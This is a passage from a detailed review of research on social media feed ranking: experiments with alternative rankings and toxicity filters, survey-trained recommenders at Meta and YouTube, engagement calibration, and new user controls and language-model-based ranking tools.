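This result is best treated as provisional, because the team had registered ten primary outcomes in advance and the fall in polarisation would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing that many. Taken alone, the 1.5-point change in warmth is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The estimates also suggest that about half of the fall came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would count as an improvement. Support for political violence, empathy for the other side and wellbeing did not change significantly, and neither did knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra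 news.

On the other hand, the result fits earlier work. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment on X in which Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts down the feed for ten days and narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points. A feed's content can probably affect polarisation slightly, even though switching to a chronological feed doesn't. These experiments don't show whether a platform should try to reduce polarisation.

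### Engagement on each platform

The paper's combined estimate for all three platforms is a loss of 0.19 minutes a day per person, which is not clearly different from zero. The separate estimates look quite different:

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
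| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| *Add News* | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

These changes are substantial as proportions, though they look tiny because people on their computers spent only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced viewing time by nearly 7 per cent on Facebook and about 12 per cent on Reddit, but increased it by 16 per cent on X. *Diverse Approval* caused almost no loss of viewing time on Facebook or Reddit but reduced it by 17 per cent on X. Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree if it lost 7 per cent.

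The paper's headline figures for the average change in time spent across all five rankings are −0.37 minutes on Facebook, +0.32 on X and −0.20 on Reddit. These almost exactly match its figures for the first two rankings alone, and it doesn't explain why. A simple average of the five estimates gives a gain of only about 0.13 minutes on X. The finding that some rankings increased time spent on X doesn't depend on these averages, but the claim that alternative rankings generally do so is less secure.

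People stayed longer on X after the extension changed its ranking. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can sometimes provide social benefits without losing engagement. X's original ranking may not have been very good at holding people's attention on a computer. People may also have switched platforms, since the extension changed all three at once. Someone who found Facebook duller, for example, may have opened X instead. If so, a company that changed only its own ranking could not count on the same gain.

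The researchers also asked people whether, in the previous two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they thought was bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, meaning that people reported worse experiences. The statistical evidence for this fall is stronger than for the fall in polarisation. Most of the fall in the index came from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, which both insert posts from accounts that people don't follow.

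People shown the *Challenging Stereotypes* ranking spent more time on X and took about 0.76 more actions a day there, such as likes and shares, against an average of about 2. They also reported worse experiences than the control group. The index of experiences combines the three platforms, so the bad experiences may have happened on Facebook or Reddit. Still, a company that tested this ranking on X and looked only at engagement would have called it a success.

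### Hiding toxic posts

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested a more drastic change, an extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. A classifier estimated what share of readers would call a text rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and the extension hid any text for which that estimate was above a third. The analysis covers 664 people over six weeks, some of whom took part during the 2024 US election campaign and others in 2025. The filter cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75 per cent to 0.05 per cent.

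It made their mental health worse. An index of symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1 point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points relative to the control group. Symptoms were still higher at a follow-up after twelve weeks. The researchers had also hidden a similar amount of content at random for some of the control group, and those people's symptoms did not rise, so seeing less content can't explain the result.

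The most likely explanation is that toxic posts are often part of people's social lives. You can still learn from a friend's rude post what she is doing and arguing about. People with filtered feeds became lonelier, by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances. The harm was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics rather than friendships. Most of the removed political posts whose side the researchers could identify agreed with the user's own politics. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, people tended to want posts attacking the other side, so the filter probably removed some posts that users would have asked to keep.

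This is a large effect for removing about one item in thirteen, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are in the main analysis, although similar proportions dropped out of each group. The researchers added the questions about loneliness only after the first wave's main survey, so the loneliness result is based on fewer people.

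The results for *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also suggest that the harm is avoidable. That ranking moved toxic posts down rather than hiding them, and it barely changed people's wellbeing. The estimate rules out a fall as large as 0.15 standard deviations, although the survey asked about good spirits and energy rather than clinical symptoms. Moving a post down instead of removing it may matter because people can still scroll to it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or treating posts by friends more leniently than those by influencers and institutions.

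Stray and colleagues couldn't measure engagement reliably in their experiment, but they report that an earlier field experiment showed that toxic posts increase it. Ranking by engagement therefore tends to keep these posts, and someone who assumed that this must be bad for readers would have predicted the wrong result here. But toxic posts can still cause harm that a survey of readers' moods would not record. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite evidence that online hatred leads to violence against minorities.

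### Personalised rankings in a shop

Behaviour looks like a better guide when people are buying things. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe a large field experiment by Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, who compared personalised product rankings with a uniform bestseller list. Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, though some shoppers gained much more than others.

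Consumer surplus is the most a buyer would have paid for something minus its price. Suppose a woman is looking for a lamp. If she is shown a list of bestsellers, she buys a lamp that costs $40 and is worth $50 to her, for a surplus of $10. If she is shown a personalised ranking, she buys a different lamp near the top that costs $45 and is worth $65 to her. Her surplus is then $20, so personalisation makes her $10 better off.

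Nobody can observe the $50 or the $65 directly, so economists usually estimate such values by fitting a model to what people buy at different prices. If shoppers regularly choose one lamp over another that costs $10 less, the model assigns the first lamp at least $10 more value. Random assignment makes the estimated effect of the ranking on purchases credible, because otherwise similar shoppers saw different lists. But it can't show that the purchases were worth the money. That conclusion requires assuming that people buy what is valuable to them, which Armstrong and Mindermann would call a normative assumption.

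Suppose the personalised ranking leads a man to buy a lamp on impulse for $45, when after a day's thought he would value it at only $35. He is $10 worse off. Under a standard model, his purchase implies that the lamp is worth at least $45 to him, so it counts as a gain or, at worst, no change. If the ranking led to more impulse purchases like this, the estimated surplus could rise while shoppers became worse off.

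The assumption is still more plausible for lamps than for videos. A price makes people stop and compare, and buyers can often return a purchase they regret, but they can't recover time spent scrolling. A shop could also check its estimates against returns. The model by Besbes and colleagues gives another reason to expect real gains, because a bestseller list serves people with unusual tastes poorly.

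The experiment compared a ranking based on purchases with a list of bestsellers, so it shows that behaviour contains useful information about individual tastes that the list lacks. It doesn't show that the ranking is better than one that also uses ratings, returns or buyers' answers a month later.

### When everyone's feed changes

In all the experiments on social media, at most a few thousand people got a new ranking. That audience was too small to give people who post a reason to write differently. If a platform moved constructive posts up for everyone, politicians, journalists and influencers would have an incentive to write more of them. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the fall in polarisation larger. It might, but people would also learn which posts the classifier scores highly, and some would write posts that sound curious and respectful without being either. Stray's team had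 to drop a classifier for nuance because it mostly picked out long comments.

Other users' behaviour would change too. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that people who are less polarised share posts that are less polarising, so each user's feed might improve further as their friends' feeds did. Engagement could fall more than estimated, because people who spend less time on Facebook post less there, which gives everyone else less reason to visit. But it could fall less than estimated if all the large platforms changed at once, because people who disliked the new feeds would have fewer places to go.

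The experiments that used browser extensions also did not cover phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Just over half of the participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded only about ten minutes a day across the three sites. Most of what they saw was probably still in the platforms' usual order, which may have diluted the effects on attitudes. The engagement figures are also harder to interpret, because a person annoyed by a rearranged feed could switch to their phone, and the extension would record a drop in use even if their total time on the platform had not changed.

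Time is another limit. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted six months, but three of the five rankings started only in October, so people had used them for about three and a half months by the final survey in January. Stray and colleagues think their results are close to the long-run effect, citing industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. But only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and a platform might need a year or more to find out whether people who report slightly worse experiences eventually leave.

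## What companies have learned from signals other than engagement

Unlike outside researchers, a platform can test a ranking on millions of people, including on their phones, and can keep a comparison group for years. Companies have used this advantage to test signals of value other than engagement, such as survey answers or quality ratings. They mostly judge these signals by retention, meaning whether people keep coming back.

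### From a survey answer to a ranking score

Platforms can't ask users about every post, so they ask some users about a few posts and predict the answers they didn't collect. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for a video feed.

The team first showed a one-question survey straight after randomly chosen videos. It asked how likely people were to return to the platform to see more posts like that one, and offered five answers. The survey appeared whether or not the person had watched the video, because otherwise the company would have heard only about videos people had chosen to watch. The team collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries.

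People who answer surveys differ from people who skip them. If heavy users answer one survey in ten and occasional users one in twenty, each answer from an occasional user should count twice as much. The researchers estimated each person's chance of answering from their age, region and past activity, and weighted the answers accordingly. This can't correct for anything the company doesn't record, such as how much surveys annoy people.

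The team then trained a simple model to predict the probability *p* that a given user would say they were "likely" or "very likely" to return after a given video. The model's inputs include the platform's existing predictions of likes and other actions, so it still uses behavioural data, but learns which behaviour tends to go with a favourable answer.

The prediction changes a video's ranking score in one of these ways:

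- If *p* is above 0.76, the video gains a fixed bonus.
- If *p* is below 0.38, it loses an amount proportional to 0.38 − *p*.
- Otherwise its score stays the same.

The team set the upper threshold so that 80 per cent of the videos above it would get a favourable answer, and the lower one so that 60 per cent of the videos below it would get an unfavourable answer. Leaving aside neutral answers, about four in ten of the demoted videos would therefore have pleased the user.

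Finally, the researchers tested the new ranking on live traffic for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, or three extra sessions in every ten thousand. Reports of bad content fell by 1.4 per cent and taps on "not interested" by 2.6 per cent. (The paper calls these percentage points, but sessions are a count, so they are presumably percentages.)

This survey asks whether people expect to come back, so someone who opens the app compulsively can truthfully answer "very likely" even if they wouldn't be glad to return. Bakhshi and colleagues favour the question because it helps to predict who returns the next day. Adding the answer to a model of people's behaviour raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. Adding answers about whether a video was worth people's time, or whether it matched their interests, made no significant difference. But if a company picks the question that best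 predicts return visits, the survey becomes a weaker check on behaviour.

Surveys can also help a company find what to avoid. *USM* (2024) describes a system that predicts answers to in-feed surveys to limit bad experiences. Ordinary ranking can leave these experiences unaddressed because people rarely give negative feedback.

### What Meta's 48.3 per cent measures

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day, a random sample of viewers rates from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. A small model learns to predict these ratings. Facebook uses the predictions to find candidate videos and in the final ranking, where videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost and those with low predicted interest move down.

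Meta's new model guesses people's interests better than an older rule did. Precision, the share of videos labelled as matches that users agreed were matches, rose from 48.3 per cent with the older rule to 63.2 per cent with the new model. Accuracy, the share of all videos labelled correctly, rose from 59.5 to 71.5 per cent. Social Media Today reported that Meta's recommendations had gone from 48.3 per cent alignment with users' true interests to more than 70 per cent, which Meta doesn't claim. The report seems to have compared the older rule's precision with the new model's accuracy.

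Both figures describe how well software predicts survey answers, not how much of the feed matches people's interests. Meta also reports the share of true matches that each method found, which rose from 45.4 to 66.1 per cent. Together, the three measures imply that users' answers made about 39 per cent of the surveyed videos count as matches. For every 1,000 videos, the results would be roughly:

| | Old rule | Survey-trained model |
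|---|---|---|
| Videos labelled as matches | 369 | 411 |
| Of these, real matches | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Correct labels in total | 595 | 715 |

The improvement over the old rule is real, but the old rule was weak. Labelling every video as a non-match would have been correct 60.7% of the time, though it would have found nothing to recommend.

In a live test of the feed with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.8 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. If the high ratings were the 39 per cent that counted as matches, their share would have risen to about 41 per cent. Meta had trained the ranking on this question, so we would expect better answers to it. Asking a different question a week later would be a stronger test of whether people were better off.

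Meta also reports better retention, without giving a figure. This could be consistent with the finding that answers about interests don't help to predict who returns the next day, because one well-chosen video may have no visible effect on the next day's visit, while a feed full of them could bring people back over time. Engagement and ratings rose together in the test, so Meta had no reason to choose between them.

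### What practitioners report

Companies keep most of what they know about these signals private. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues tried to collect some of it at a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Their paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), combines what the participants said with public evidence and leaked documents, but does not name their employers.

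The participants still saw some value in engagement. Several platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time there and were less likely to stay. In Twitter's long-running experiment, users with the chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. However, the standard rankings in these comparisons also included ratings of quality and many other terms, so the differences can't be attributed to engagement predictions alone.

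Five of the seven platforms already used models that predict survey answers. One reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Predictions this weak can still improve a feed on average, but they will often be wrong about a particular post.

The wording of a survey strongly affects the answers. Participants said that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low standard. YouTube once addressed this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". People also give different answers when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world.

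A company can exploit this sensitivity. According to former employees, Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to reduce misinformation, but if a company tries questions until one supports a decision it has already made, the answers are poor evidence that users wanted that decision.

A quality rating is a score that a post gets regardless of who views it. It may come from paid raters, software trained on their judgements, or simple rules, such as marking down copied content. Some platforms also rate a post more highly if it appeals to people who usually disagree. Participants generally believed that many quality ratings improve long-term retention, and there are public examples of this.

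The evidence for surveys is weaker. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, though others did not. The paper's abstract states that surveys can increase retention, but the body says the authors know of no clear public evidence on this.

### YouTube and the length of a test

YouTube has changed its objective more than once. In 2012, it switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time, which is also a form of engagement. Clicks fell at first, but the company reported that retention rose in the long run.

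YouTube later began to ask viewers what they thought of particular videos. Few people answer, so the company trained a neural network to predict what everyone else would have said. A 2019 paper describes how it used these predictions in its ranking alongside behaviour. YouTube has therefore added satisfaction to its objective while keeping watch time. Cunningham and colleagues cite no public test that isolates the surveys' effect on viewers.

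YouTube tested a quality rating by moving down videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5 per cent lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that kept the old ranking.

Facebook removed some of the quality ratings from the ranking for a random group of users. The main effect was that they saw more clickbait and more pages built to carry advertisements. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than others.

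Platforms typically test a new feature for a week or two before deciding whether to launch it. A test of that length would have counted against YouTube's change and in favour of Facebook's removal of quality ratings. In both cases, following the result would have reduced activity in the long run. A company that stops measuring too soon can therefore unintentionally harm its users and itself.

These cases suggest that people eventually tire of trashy content. They don't show that people were better off whenever activity rose, and they provide no evidence about content that people regret but keep coming back to.

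### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions". It said it wanted to favour exchanges between people over passive viewing. Ranking software can't observe whether an exchange is meaningful, so it relies on actions such as comments and shares. The new objective was therefore still largely engagement, though of kinds that Facebook considered better for people.

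There was some reason to expect this to work. Workshop participants said that actions that take more effort, such as writing a longer comment, tend to be more valuable for retention than quick ones. This fits the view of Agan and colleagues that slower choices make better training data.

Facebook kept a group of users on the old ranking for comparison. According to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues summarise, the new ranking led 0.5 per cent more people to report the highest level of satisfaction. If 2,000 people in 10,000 gave the top answer under the old ranking, about 2,010 would do so under the new one. According to a 2019 document, the effects on satisfaction, on relevance and on whether people saw posts by those who mattered to them were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing after six months.

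With samples that large, Facebook would probably have noticed a substantial benefit to the average user. But the average could have hidden harm to some people if others benefited. The comparison also can't detect changes that affected both groups, such as publishers writing more provocative posts because those now ranked well.

Comments were a particular problem in politics, where they are often arguments. Facebook's analysts found in 2019 that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score badly on the company's measure of quality. In 2020, they found that users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it was among those with the widest reach. Neither analysis compares the feed with its pre-2018 version, so they don't show how much MSI contributed to these problems.

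In 2021, Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also used different rules for politics and health than for other topics. People use comments both to congratulate someone on a birth and to abuse a senator, and a single weight for comments counts both equally.

### Calibrating behaviour against a rare complaint

Facebook's staff had to decide for themselves how much a comment was worth. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to estimate such values from data on Twitter's notifications about tweets. They assume that a user either values a notification or doesn't, and that nobody presses "See less often" on one they value. People rarely press the button, but they do so deliberately, and the model uses it as a reference for interpreting their other actions.

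The percentages in this example are invented. Suppose people value half of their notifications and press the button on 1 per cent of all of them. They press it only on notifications they don't value, so they press it on 2 per cent of those. Now suppose they press it on only 0.1 per cent of notifications about tweets they have liked. If they still press it on 2 per cent of the notifications they don't value, then they don't value 5 per cent of the notifications about liked tweets, and value the other 95 per cent.

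Clicks are harder to interpret, because people often click to find out what a tweet is about before deciding that they don't want it. Suppose people press the button on 1.4 per cent of the notifications they click on. The same calculation, which assumes that they press it on 2 per cent of the notifications they don't value, implies that they value only 30 per cent of those they click on, which would make a click a bad sign. But if people who have clicked press it on 4 per cent of the notifications they don't value, they value 65 per cent of what they click on.

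Something similar happened with Twitter's real data, which covered millions of users over three days. Before the researchers allowed for this, a click implied a 32 per cent chance that the user valued the notification. Afterwards, the results included:

| What the user did | Estimated chance that they valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 65% |
| Watched a video | 77% |
| Replied | 93% |
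| Liked the tweet | 95% |
| Retweeted it | 96% |
| Stayed on it for more than 20 seconds | 99% |
| Quoted it with a comment | 100% |

In this model, a reply is slightly weaker evidence of value than a like. Twitter's 2023 code gave replies a much larger weight than likes. These estimates don't support that choice if Twitter made it because replies seemed to show more value, rather than because they are rarer.

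The correction for clicks depends on the bold assumption that nobody valued any of the notifications in a sample Twitter had sent at random. The researchers used that sample to estimate how often people click on notifications they don't value. They also assumed that people valued half of the notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm. If the algorithm was good at attracting clicks for reasons other than value, the model would wrongly count those clicks as signs of value. Milli and colleagues call the method rough and say it should be used with care.

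The button also determines what "value" means here. The model measures something close to "the user wouldn't ask to see less of this", which differs from "the user is better off for having seen it". For example, someone who enjoys quoting tweets to mock them has no reason to ask for fewer of them. The researchers checked that the estimates looked reasonable and also recommended comparing them with survey answers, but did not report such a comparison.

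### Return visits and habit

Another possible source of evidence is what people do after they leave. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that each session makes a user more likely to return for two reasons. Impulse (system 1) draws them back strongly but briefly, while the utility they got from the session (system 2) has a longer effect. At any moment, the rate at which a user visits is:

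base rate + Σ (*α*₁*β*₁e^(−*β*₁*t*) + *α*₂*β*₂e^(−*β*₂*t*))

The sum runs over all past sessions, and *t* is the time since each one. The number of extra visits that a session directly causes is *α*₁ through impulse and *α*₂ through utility. The effects fade at speeds *β*₁ and *β*₂, and the model assumes that impulse fades faster. In most of the simulations, *β*₁ is 4 and *β*₂ is 1. If the unit of time is a day and both *α*s are 0.4, one session has these effects:

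| Time since the session | Added visits per day from impulse | Added visits per day from utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 12 hours | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 1 day | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Impulse and utility each cause 0.4 extra visits in total, so counting visits would not distinguish them, but their timing does. The method compares how quickly visits decline after sessions with different content to estimate which content the user finds useful and which only draws them back. The platform can then rank content by its estimated usefulness. This avoids the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues found with session length, because the method doesn't use session length.

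Agarwal and colleagues prove that both effects can be recovered from enough data if the model is right. One condition is that what a user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. An ordinary recommender violates this condition because it keeps learning from visits. The method also needs a lot of data. One simulation used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions for a single user, and a person who opened an app twenty times a day would take about 140 years to produce that many sessions. They suggest pooling data from similar users.

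The tests of the method used only simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. When impulse and utility favoured different content, ranking by a mixture of the two gave users about half as much utility as ranking by estimated utility. The method can't separate the effects of impulse and utility if both fade at the same speed.

Habit makes this a serious difficulty because its effects can last for weeks, as the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed. A habit unrelated to content would distort the estimates little, because the model could include those visits in the base rate. But if moreish videos build a stronger habit than others, the model would count that lasting effect as utility, and the platform would recommend more of them.

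The paper acknowledges leaving out long-term addictive use. Fear of missing out causes a similar problem, since students who would have paid to be rid of TikTok kept returning to it. A company using this method could check whether the people who supposedly get the most utility also set time limits or say in surveys that they want to visit less.

Every test that measures success by retention has the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues themselves warn that a platform could raise its daily user count by showing content so moreish that the impulse to return never has time to fade.

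### Extra viewing on Netflix

A company can measure how much engagement its recommender adds without claiming that the engagement is good for anyone. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of viewing choices to data from two million American Netflix users. It estimates that engagement would fall by 12 per cent if Netflix showed everyone the most popular titles, and by 4 per cent if it returned to the kind of algorithm it used a decade earlier. The model's predictions of how people switch between titles agreed fairly well with the results of an experiment in which Netflix changed its recommendations at random.

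The study also separates the effect of a recommendation from what people would have watched anyway. People are much more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51 per cent of that difference comes from Netflix recommending titles to people who were already inclined to watch them. Another 42 per cent comes from these people responding more strongly to the recommendation, and 7 per cent is the effect a recommendation would have on anybody. A company that credited its recommender with the whole difference would overstate its influence by about a factor of two.

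Moderately popular titles gained the most from good targeting, and very niche ones gained less. Besbes and colleagues' model suggests that a niche title could still be worth a great deal to the few people who find it, and viewing figures would not show that value.

Zielnicki and colleagues write that greater retention should reflect greater welfare, but they decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users. Someone who watches an extra film could have a good evening or lose a night's sleep, and their model counts one title watched in either case.

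### What outsiders can check

Companies decide which of these results to publish. They tend to launch features that did well in tests and have little reason to write about the others. The two accounts of survey-trained ranking at Meta report improvements on almost every measure, including engagement. That could mean that users' and the company's interests align more than critics think, or that Meta doesn't launch or describe systems where they conflict.

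Internal documents are useful partly because nobody wrote them for the public. Facebook's findings that its 2018 change hardly affected satisfaction or wellbeing did not help its reputation, so they are more credible than a press release would be. But leakers also choose which documents to release, and a summary of a slide may leave out the analysts' methods.

The workshop's claims are hard to check because they come from unnamed platforms. They deserve more trust where participants admitted failures, such as being unable to change satisfaction, than where they said their methods work. The Netflix findings come from five authors who hold a financial stake in the company and a sixth who was once its paid contractor, but the paper explains its method in enough detail for another streaming service to repeat it.

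Outsiders could ask a sample of Reels viewers whether the videos match their interests, and repeat the question with different wording. But only Meta can switch off the survey model for a random half of those viewers to see what difference it makes, and outsiders would not know if the result was disappointing.

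## Letting users tell the system what they want

A survey collects answers only to the questions a company chose to ask. Platforms have recently begun to let users volunteer what they want, by choosing topics or writing a request in ordinary words. A request can express something that clicks can't, as when someone who has never watched an Italian lesson asks for one. But requests help only if people make them and the ranking gives them enough weight.

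### Meta's new controls

Instagram began testing a control called Your Algorithm in October 2025, according to Social Media Today. It shows users the topics the system has inferred from their behaviour and lets them remove topics, add new ones and name subjects they want to see less of. The control launched for Reels in the US on 10 December 2025, followed by the Explore page on 15 April 2026 and the main feed on 10 June, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), a post the company has since updated. So far Instagram offers it only in English. Changes apply across the whole app, and a label such as "From Running" marks posts that appear because of a listed topic.

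Instagram's Your Algorithm control covers topics and little else. Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow. They couldn't ask for fewer adverts either, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, although the reporter found that the feed adapted quickly when she changed her topics. The lack of an option for followed accounts is odd, given how Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explains the need for such tools. He wrote that following people used to be a meaningful way to shape a feed, but that it "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over.

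Some users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, were addressing posts to the algorithm before there was a feature that responded to them. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced in February that such posts would now work in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. A user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want more or less of, and their feed changes for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026) reports that Threads added a private version called Your Algo in June, with requests that last one, three or seven days. Privacy probably changes what people ask for, since few would publicly request more celebrity gossip.

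The time limits suit a temporary preference, such as avoiding spoilers for a television series, but someone who always wants less stressful news would have to repeat the request every week.

Meta has also added tools to Facebook that accept more detail. Users can manage a list of topics, and when they tap "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it and let them answer in their own words. Meta says recommendations respond within the same session, and that the system combines the text with what it has inferred from behaviour. The announcement gives no figure for how much weight the text gets.

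Changing the topics in a feed doesn't necessarily change the ranking objective. If a man asks for more pottery and the company still ranks pottery videos by predicted engagement, he will get the ones that are hardest to stop watching, which Kleinberg and colleagues would call the most moreish. Feedback in his own words, such as "fewer clips that make me wait for the ending", could address this, but the system would have to predict which videos fit that description.

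### Turning a sentence into a score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, show one way to do this. They start from the usual weighted sum of predicted actions and add a term for the request:

score = usual score + *w* × predicted satisfaction with the item, given the request

The company chooses the weight *w*. The prediction is difficult because nobody has data on how satisfied a particular person would be with a particular film after asking for, say, "movies with inclement weather". A language model can make a reasonable guess, but running it on every item for each request would be far too slow on a platform with billions of items.

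The researchers therefore used language models to produce training data in advance. One model wrote ten kinds of requests that users of MovieLens, the collection of film ratings, might make. Another scored how well randomly chosen films matched those requests, which gave 220,000 examples. The team then trained a smaller system to imitate those scores. It turns each request and each film into a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists number by number, and adds up the products.

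In a toy version with two numbers, the first could stand for calmness and the second for the sea. A request for calm films about the sea might be (0.8, 0.6), a documentary about whales (0.9, 0.9) and *Jaws* (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying each film's numbers by the matching numbers in the request and adding the results gives the documentary 0.72 + 0.54 = 1.26 and *Jaws* 0.08 + 0.54 = 0.62. The real lists are much longer, and their entries don't have such clear meanings. Since the system can work out the films' numbers beforehand, a new request requires only one run of a language model. The method is also fast enough to influence which items enter the candidate pool, whereas a tool that only reorders a finished feed can't add anything the platform left out.

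Adding the two scores worked poorly in practice, so the researchers ranked all the films by each score separately and combined the ranks. They set *w*, the weight on the request rank, to 0.995. If engagement got the remaining 0.005, it still mattered, because MovieLens contains about 87,000 films. A film ranked first for the request and 80,000th for engagement would get 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 80,000 ≈ 401. A film ranked 300th for the request and first for engagement would get about 299, which is better because lower numbers rank higher. The request would therefore narrow the choice to a few hundred films, and engagement would have a large effect on which of those ranked highest.

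### Nineteen film enthusiasts

Carroll and colleagues tested the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for their ideal recommendations using filters for genre and decade, and another eight using the same filters plus a box for written requests. The first four results below are ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
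|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2* |
| Sense of control | 4.4 | 5.4* |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7* |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5%* |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

(An asterisk marks a significant difference.)

According to the paper's abstract, requests increased satisfaction "without reducing engagement". The study found no significant difference in engagement, but with 19 participants it could have missed a moderate drop. It also measured engagement by presses of a button marked "Interested", not by viewing. The participants knew which version had the new feature, they were keen on films, and some were the researchers' personal contacts. The gain in ease of expression is still too large to dismiss for these reasons, and we would expect it when people can write a sentence instead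 of ticking "1990s" and "comedy".

A simulation tested how much requests could change a feed. The researchers picked two MovieLens users at random and had a language model write up to three requests to make the first user's recommendations resemble the second's. Compared with the best filters, requests removed a further 30 to 45 per cent of the remaining difference. The language model was given the target feed, though, which a real user wouldn't have. One participant in the Letterboxd study wrote a detailed request and then realised she didn't want exactly what she had asked for, so she made it vaguer.

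CTRL-Rec scores one item at a time, so it can't handle a request for a feed that is half comedy and half documentary. The young adult who wanted Fox News and CNN side by side would still have no way to ask for that.

### Sliders for personal values

People who write their own requests have to think of what to ask for. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) instead gave people a fixed list of 19 basic values, the same ones Epstein and colleagues used to audit X. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The system multiplies each rating by the weight for that value and adds the results to get the post's score.

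A user might set caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and wealth to −1. A post about a colleague's promotion party, rated 3 for caring, 4 for achievement and 1 for wealth, then scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. A post showing off a new car, rated 2 for achievement and 6 for wealth, scores 1 − 6 = −5. The system ranks the party post near the top and the car post near the bottom. Engagement does not affect the score, but all the posts came from X's For You feed, so X's own ranking had already selected them.

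The language model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, slightly less than the typical difference between one person's ratings and other people's. That is a respectable result, but it also means people often disagree about which values a post expresses.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then re-ranked each person's feed by one of their top values and showed it beside X's version, without labels. When people were asked which feed contained more of that value, they chose correctly 76 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They were right 90 per cent of the time for caring, but did no better than chance for "interpersonal conformity", which the researchers had presented as respect, meaning avoiding upsetting others.

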